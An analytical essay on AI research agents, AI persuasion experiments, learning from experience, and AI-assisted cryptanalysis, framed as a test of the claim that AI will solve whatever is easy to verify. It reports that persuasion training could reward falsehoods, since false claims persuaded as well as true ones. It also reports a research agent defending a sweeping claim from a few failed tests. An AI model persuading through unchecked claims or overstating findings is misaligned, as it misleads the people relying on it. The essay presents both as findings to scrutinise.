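Instruments can measure a chip's power consumption or a patient's lung capacity, but not the quality of a research paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore relied on expert judges. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The papers hadn't been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

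One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and separate credits for GPUs.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. In a survey before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

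The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own, but the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time defending the claim that no good detector was possible. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called that claim "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

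The agents did have an automatic check, because other AI systems reviewed their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case AI reviews could serve as a reward for training. But both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A test would need to include good papers too. Even a reviewer that passed it might become less reliable once agents were trained on its scores.

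When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a real-world dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Neither bias seems enough to explain such low scores. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

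Two questions can't support a general conclusion about AI research, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further trials with newer models. The sample is small because verification was slow, with experts taking days to grade each paper. Even so, within the same project, the agents succeeded at tasks where a program either runs or crashes, but failed at deciding which experiments were worth running.

### Persuasion without training for it

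Persuasion also lacks an exact check, yet AI already does better at it than experts, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or an AI that argued for it. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

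The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
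| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the follow-up study alone, while the others pool all three.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

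The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. This resembles Deep Blue's victory through faster search. The advantage is still real, because an AI doesn't have to write slowly outside an experiment.

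An immediate change of opinion is a poor proxy for a lasting one. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe no special training for persuasion. In the policy experiments, they instructed the models to persuade by providing information. That instruction came from earlier large experiments, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in which factual richness mattered more than personalising the message or using a bigger model. So researchers chose the strategy through slow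 experiments on people, and the models could already carry it out.

This is good evidence that AI can outperform experts at a task without being trained with an easy way to verify its answers on that task. It doesn't contradict Wei's law, which is only about tasks that are easy to verify, and it supports Amodei's view that skills carry over to other tasks. However, the companies haven't published everything they trained these models on, and training that rewards answers people like may have taught the models to persuade.

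Persuasion is also easier to verify than it seems. Participants earned £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation costs £2.80. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and the same number of conversations would cost about £14 million, which a large AI company could afford. Each score would be noisy, because people differ in how easily they change their minds, but averaging would reduce the noise. Hackenburg and colleagues are withholding most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use them with the measured changes of opinion to train more persuasive models.

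Such training could reward falsehoods, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in these experiments, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Training AI to do research based on the approval of readers who can't check the work would have the same weakness, since a long list of confident claims might earn more approval than a correct one.

### Learning from the world, at the world's speed

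Two essays from 2025 draw opposite lessons about problems like these. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict that AI agents will move beyond games and proofs and reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience of acting in the world. They expect this experience to far exceed the supply of human data. The rewards would come from measurable consequences instead of human raters' opinions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback would adjust how much each one counted.

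Their leading example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with the proof checker Lean. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that they date the new era from AlphaProof. But it is weak evidence for learning in the real world, because Lean checks proofs exactly and quickly. Persuasion fits their argument better, since each conversation produces a measurable result within minutes and little is lost if an attempt fails. The health assistant is a harder case, because steps and sleep are proxies for health and the user can't give useful feedback on an illness that appears ten years later.

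In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the trial of AI researchers, compare AI to electricity. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. They expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. They also argue that benchmark scores predict usefulness poorly.

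One of their best examples is software from the company Epic that warned hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helps to identify sepsis only after somebody has suspected it. The tests were fast and automatic, but they didn't measure how well the software warned of sepsis that nobody had yet suspected.

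Drug trials support Narayanan and Kapoor more strongly than the other cases here. An agent learning from the rentosertib trial would have waited 12 weeks for results from 71 people, after years of work to reach the trial. More computing power wouldn't make the patients' lungs respond sooner. Better simulations might eventually replace some of these trials, but researchers would first need trials to show that the simulations predict what happens in patients.

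Silver and Sutton mainly describe what AI could learn, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe how fast it will change the world, so their two essays conflict less than the titles suggest. They disagree most where an agent must act in the world to learn, because slow adoption then also slows learning. AlphaChip had unusually favourable conditions for adoption, because the same company built the program and the chips. Yet Goldie and colleagues write that even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on Google's measures, they had to work for a long time before the TPU team trusted it enough to use its layouts.

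## What counts as a counterexample

A computer can check a secret key without patients or a 12-week trial. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, encrypts data in 128-bit blocks, and its shortest keys are also 128 bits long. Suppose an attacker trying to find the key knows two blocks of a message and their encrypted forms. A computer can test a candidate key in less than a microsecond by encrypting both blocks with it and comparing the results with the known encrypted forms. With only one block, about one wrong key would typically also fit by chance. A correct key certainly exists, because someone used it to encrypt the message.

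There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and an attacker who tries them one by one will on average find the right one halfway through. At 10^18 checks a second, that takes 1.7 × 10^20 seconds, or about 5 trillion years, nearly 400 times the age of the universe.

Factoring large numbers is similar. RSA, another widely used encryption method, relies on a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can check them with a single multiplication and work out the private key. The public number is usually 2,048 bits long today, or 617 digits.

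### A check that gives no hints

The blogger Alperen Keles uses factoring to argue that a perfect verifier isn't enough. In chess or programming, a learner can compare two attempts and see which was better. Checking a wrong pair of factors shows only that it is wrong, not by how much. Keles therefore proposes that AI is limited to problems where progress can be verified, which in effect makes Wei's fifth condition, continuous reward, a requirement.

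The key search would be easy if the check reported how many of the 128 bits were right. An attacker could flip one bit at a time, see whether the count rose or fell, and have the whole key after at most 129 checks. But AES output doesn't show how close a guess is, because a key with one wrong bit produces output in which about half the bits are wrong, just as a random key does.

Factoring 8,051, which is 83 × 97, by trial division has the same problem. Dividing by 82, one less than a factor, leaves a remainder of 15, while dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so a small remainder doesn't mean the guess was close to a factor.

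Many older ciphers give hints, because a partly correct key makes part of the message readable. That may be one reason GPT-6 Astra needed only six hours to read a coded military letter from 1809, a case described in TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'*.

Keles goes too far, though, in writing that nobody has found anything essentially better than brute force for factoring. Trial division on a 2,048-bit RSA number could mean testing around 10^308 divisors. The general number field sieve, the best known method for ordinary computers, takes roughly

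exp(1.923 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3))

steps, or about 10^35 for a number *n* of that size. It uses an old trick with squares. Since 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7², the number 8,051 equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. For a large number, suitable squares are too rare to find directly, so the sieve collects many millions of smaller relations and combines them into two squares. Each relation is easy to check, and the running total shows how close the computation is to finishing. Mathematicians thus created a measure of progress that the verifier doesn't supply. A problem that gives no hints today may give some once somebody finds a better way to approach it.

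### How far AI has got

In December 2019, the largest RSA challenge number factored to date had 795 bits, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Cook's *New RSA number factored* reports that the record rose to 862 bits in September 2026. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle GPUs to factor an 896-bit number, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). By the formula above, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one.

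In November DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys. But Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. After a weekend of rumours that someone had broken 2,048-bit keys, Metz confirmed in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody had.

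Modern ciphers such as AES scramble a message in many repeated steps called rounds. Researchers usually attack versions with fewer rounds, where some pattern survives. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) recounts how, in 2019, Aron Gohr trained neural networks to recognise pairs of messages encrypted with seven rounds of Speck32/64, a small cipher, and used this approach to attack 11 rounds. The attacker guesses the key for the last round, undoes that round and checks whether the network detects a pattern. A right guess makes the pattern clearer. Because each round's key has only 16 bits, the attacker can look for the key one piece at a time.

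In *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues extended this kind of attack to 17 rounds of another small cipher, assuming the attacker can see messages encrypted with two related keys. Language models have since found attacks without any special training on the cipher. The last three rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

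| Cipher | Rounds in the full cipher | Rounds attacked | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speck32/64 | 22 | 11 | Trained network, 2019 |
| Simeck32/64 | 32 | 17 | Trained network, 2025 |
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | Claude, 2026; far too slow to run |
| LEA | 24 | 13 | Claude, 2026; under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 32 | 6 | Claude, 2026; practical |

Anthropic calculates that the AES attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. But it still needs about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the attack a small step and doubts that the calculated speedup would fully hold in practice. The attack is also hard to verify. Anyone can test a proposed key instantly, but nobody can run the attack, and two Anthropic researchers needed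 nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

AI has done better against newer and less studied designs. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review before Claude found an unexploited symmetry in its mathematics. This reduced the number of steps needed to break a small version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) reports that two Claude models independently found the same way to recover the key of the full-strength SpoC cipher from just two queries.

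These successes depended on finding weaknesses that the designers had missed. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes how AI agents found faults in eight published constructions, including a scheme for committing to a secret message in which the commitment could later be opened as any message. Every fault was in what had been built on top of a hard problem. Finding these faults is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that AI can solve the underlying problems.

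### Two meanings of "possible to solve"

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve" and easy to verify. On one reading, a task is possible to solve if a solution exists. The AES key and the prime factors exist, so on this reading the law predicts that AI will find them.

AES and RSA refute this prediction only if they are as hard to break as they seem, which nobody has proved. A simpler example without this doubt is a sealed device that holds a random 128-bit password and answers only yes or no to each guess. Because the password is random and a wrong guess rules out only itself, an ordinary computer must try at least half the possibilities on average, whatever method it uses. The 5 trillion years then follow from arithmetic. If "possible to solve" means that a solution exists, this device refutes the law.

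Wei could reply that he meant solutions people can feasibly find. This is the more charitable reading, and probably the intended one, but it makes the law hard to test. For most open problems, we can learn that a solution can feasibly be found only by finding it. If AI fails to solve a problem, the problem may not have been feasible, so the failure wouldn't refute the law.

The law isn't completely circular on this reading, because people sometimes know a task is feasible before AI has done it. If human experts or conventional software can do a task with realistic resources, a lasting failure by AI would count against the law. NetHack is one such task, since people do win it.

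Wei's narrower prediction about the next few years covers only solvable problems that meet all five of his conditions. One condition is a continuous reward, which neither key search nor factoring offers when answers are checked by simple multiplication or by trying the key. He suggests averaging over many examples instead, and an AI system could practise on shorter keys or fewer rounds. But a pattern that a method exploits after seven rounds of a cipher may no longer be there after 20.

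### Does Hassabis's conjecture avoid the problem?

Hassabis's conjecture has a different limit: it covers only patterns "generated or found in nature", on the grounds that natural things have survived some process of selection. Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and unstable orbits didn't last. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he says the conjecture may not extend to factoring. If the numbers contain no pattern, a network has nothing to learn, which leaves only brute force or perhaps a quantum computer.

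This improves on "possible to solve", because people can usually tell whether something is natural before they try to model it. But the conjecture doesn't explain why AI did so well at Go, which people invented, or predict which other artificial problems AI will solve.

The word "pattern" also makes the claim partly circular again. Hassabis concedes that chaotic systems, in which a tiny change at the start can lead to a very different outcome, could be difficult to model. If a learning algorithm fails on turbulent air, a defender of the claim can say that there was no pattern to find. To rule out that reply, the defender would have to say in advance how accurate the forecast must be and how far ahead it must reach.

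Quantum computers are a harder case. They are physical systems, and in theory a large one could factor numbers quickly. If classical algorithms can efficiently model anything that nature can generate, they should be able to model that machine's output too, and so factor the numbers. Hassabis must therefore either accept that ordinary computers can factor efficiently or exclude engineered machines from "nature". He acknowledged in his Nobel lecture that classical models of some quantum systems could have big implications for complexity theory.

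### P, NP and boards of fixed size

Computer scientists make the question of whether easy checking implies easy solving precise by asking whether P equals NP. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2^*n*, which eventually outgrows any fixed power, is about 10^30. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

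If P equals NP, every problem with a fast check also has a fast method of solution, in this technical sense of "fast". Most experts think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that they differ would mean that for some easily checked problems, no method, AI or otherwise, is fast on every case at every size. It wouldn't show that the cases people care about are hard, and factoring could still turn out to be easy.

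The best proven upper bound on the time needed to factor a number dates from 1992 and comes to about 10^44 steps for a 2,048-bit number. It guarantees that one method needs no more steps than that, but it does not rule out faster methods. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports a claimed improvement for very large numbers from a Google system called Cogentic, although Google had not yet released the Lean files needed to check it. The new formula contains such a large constant that, at 2,048 bits, its guarantee is no better than that of trial division.

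Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an *n* × *n* board takes time exponential in *n*. J. M. Robson proved the same for checkers and for Go under its basic rule against repetition. So no program can play any of these games perfectly and efficiently on boards of every size, whether or not P equals NP.

These theorems don't apply to the boards people use, where *n* is fixed and a program could in principle look up every move in an enormous table. Schaeffer's team weakly solved ordinary 8×8 checkers, although the general version is provably hard. The theorems also don't show how hard it is to beat people, who don't play perfectly. AES-128 has a fixed size too, so confidence in it comes from decades of failed attacks rather than from a proof.

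Perfect play in chess is a poor counterexample to Wei's law because, as with perfect play in Go, there is no known fast way to check it.

### Five tests

A failure has to meet several conditions before it counts as good evidence against the claim:

1. **Somebody fixed the verifier beforehand.** Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, points out that a program can't check the answer to a competition maths problem without the answer key. A check of that kind is fair on solved problems, but it can't guide a system on an open one.
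2. **A solution is known to exist.** An RSA number passes, because somebody made it by multiplying two primes. An open conjecture may have no proof or disproof at all.
3. **People made a serious effort.** Claude's first runs on AES ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. Only after a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas did it find the improved attack, at a cost of about $100,000. Had the researcher stopped after the first runs, the failure would have meant very little.
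4. **The failure isn't confined to one method.** A result about self-play isn't a result about AI in general.
5. **Somebody stated a deadline.** Otherwise success may always be a year away.

| Case | Verifier fixed? | Solution exists? | Serious effort? | Several methods failed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding an AES-128 key | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly by people | Yes |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly by people | Yes |
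| Winning NetHack reliably | Yes | Yes, people win | Some | Yes |
| Seven-heap Nim by self-play | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An unsolved Erdős problem | Yes | Unknown | Varies | Varies |

None of these cases has an agreed deadline. The first two come closest to refuting the law on the reading that a solution need only exist. NetHack is the most useful on the other reading, because nobody can say that winning is infeasible. A proponent could turn NetHack into a proper test by predicting, for example, that by the end of 2030 an AI system with a budget of $10 million will win at least half of 100 new games. If that prediction failed, it would be a clear counterexample.

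### "Not yet" and "not really verifiable"

Without such a prediction, a defender can answer any failure with "not yet". This answer is often right, as it would have been for Stratego in 2022, three years before Ataraxos succeeded. But a defender could have given the same answer if Ataraxos had lost, so it doesn't tell anyone what to expect unless it comes with a date.

The other common defence, which can also be right, is that the problem wasn't really verifiable. AlphaChip's cost formula barely tracked the timing of the finished chip, and researchers could measure that without knowing whether AlphaChip would succeed. The defence is much weaker when someone notices the fault in the verifier only because AI has failed. A failure should count against the law if a success on the same problem would have counted as support for it.

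Critics can protect their view in similar ways, by saying that a program won only by brute force, that people did the important part, or that the problem was easier than it looked. Each objection is sometimes correct, but critics should also say beforehand which result would change their minds.

### Who chose the problems?

Even fair tests can mislead when researchers choose problems that suit their methods. Hassabis called games "the perfect proving ground" for AI, and DeepMind looked for scientific problems with similar features.

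Suppose there are 1,000 verifiable problems, and researchers can recognise 100 that suit current methods. AI would solve 90% of those and 5% of the rest. If researchers try only the promising ones, they will report a success rate of 90%, but the true rate across all 1,000 is (90 + 45) / 1,000, or 13.5%. The conclusion that AI reliably solves verifiable problems would then be badly wrong, even if every reported result were genuine.

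Benchmarks go through a second round of selection after publication. Researchers want a test that separates good systems from bad ones, so a benchmark where every system scores zero for years attracts little interest. Most of the benchmarks that become famous are ones where scores started low and then rose.

Cryptographers, by contrast, look for problems that resist every known method and drop those that don't. An attack that ran in an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate in a US government contest for encryption standards. AES has survived since 2001 partly because its designers made patterns in its output so hard to find. AI's failure to break AES is therefore no more typical of verifiable problems than its success at Go.

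A better estimate would come from listing problems before anyone tries them, drawing a random sample and publishing every failure. The Erdős benchmark, where Astra settled two of 68 conjectures, came close, although Bloom picked the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Companies could also publish more of their failures. After Anthropic announced a theoretical weakness in quantum-resistant encryption in November, experts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* called for AI companies to disclose what they had tried, what had withstood those attempts and how much effort each had taken.
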